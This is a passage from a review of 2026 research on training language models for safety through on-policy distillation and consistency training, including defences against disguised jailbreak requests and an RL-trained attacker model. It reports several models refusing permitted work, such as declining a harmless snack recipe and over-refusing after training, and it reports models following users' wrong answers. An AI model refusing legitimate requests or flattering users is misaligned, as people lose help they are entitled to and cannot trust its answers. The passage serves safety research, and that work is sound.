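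The clearer benefit of on-policy training may be that the student forgets less. When Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt from Qwen2.5-7B into the 3B model, the on-policy student kept its accuracy on medical questions and finished about 4 points above the off-policy student. The teacher also needs to stay fixed. When it shared the student's changing weights, accuracy on the medical task fell from 56.8 to 50.0 per cent, and training sometimes became unstable.

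However, these results measure how well the distilled assistant judges other people's statements, not whether it declines harmful requests. A model can recognise hate speech perfectly and still help someone write it, so the results provide little evidence of how the assistant would respond to adversarial prompts.

### Training on pairs of prompts

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, published in May 2026, tested behaviour more directly. A fixed copy of the model again scores the student's own answers, but the two copies can receive any pair of related inputs. For each token yₜ that the student writes, training tries to reduce:

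δₜ = log p_student(yₜ) − log p_teacher(yₜ)

Each model calculates its probability from its own input. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, δ is about 1.39, and training makes the token less likely.

One of their three tasks is context distillation with a different context for each request. The teacher's prompt contains a safety fact, such as that children under two shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and an instruction to answer helpfully and mention the danger. The student's prompt contains only a parent's request for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes. The 104 facts cover seven fields, such as health, and training and testing used different fields. A student could therefore do well only if the training taught it to mention dangers it had already learned about.

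On this test, the on-policy method beat fine-tuning on the teacher's answers with two of the three models and equalled it with the third. But it made Llama-3.1-8B too cautious. That model's score on harmless requests in the same fields fell from 0.89 to 0.81 out of 1, while the other two models didn't get worse. The published example about cherry tomatoes shows the same tendency. The student explains the choking risk but opens by saying it can't recommend such a recipe, although the teacher's instructions were not to refuse.

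For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues reversed the arrangement and gave the teacher less text than the student. The teacher received a plainly worded harmful request, which it refused. The student received the same request in disguise and learned to respond as if it were plainly worded. A similar method taught models to ignore a user who insists on a wrong answer. Averaged over three models, the share of answers that followed the user's mistake fell from 15.4 to 8.1 per cent. Training on fixed answers reduced it to 11.2 per cent.

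After training on 100 disguised requests, the models faced jailbreaks of 100 others. These are the percentages that succeeded:

| Model | No extra training | Fixed answers | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36 | 0 | 1 |

The two training methods are about equal here. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model, which is much closer to a person who adapts to the assistant's replies. The attacker broke about 97 per cent of the test cases on the untrained models, and 0 and 1 per cent on the two Qwen3 models with on-policy training. It is unclear how much better this is than training on fixed answers, because the study's figures for the latter conflict. The detailed results give attack success rates of about 12 and 4 per cent on the two Qwen3 models, the abstract gives an average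 defence rate of 87 per cent, and the introduction gives 87 per cent as the attacker's success rate.

After jailbreak training with the older method, which uses fixed answers, gpt-oss-20b refused far more than it should have, and its accuracy fell below 10 per cent on tests of science, maths and instruction-following. The on-policy version kept much more of its ability, but it is slower to train because the student has to write new answers at every step and the teacher has to score them.

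Han and colleagues accept a form of the objection to distillation. Their method adds no knowledge, and the teacher's prompted behaviour limits the training signal. If no prompt gets the teacher to behave well, the student has nothing useful to copy. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that students can overtake their teachers, because those students became more reliable at something their teachers could already do. It also explains why the jailbreak training worked so well, since its teachers already refused plainly worded requests. A base model with the HHH prompt would be a much weaker teacher of refusals.

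Both 2026 studies started from tuned models, and neither distilled a set of example conversations into a base model. Han and colleagues compared their method only with other kinds of consistency training, so it is unknown whether the method would do better than reinforcement learning from human feedback.
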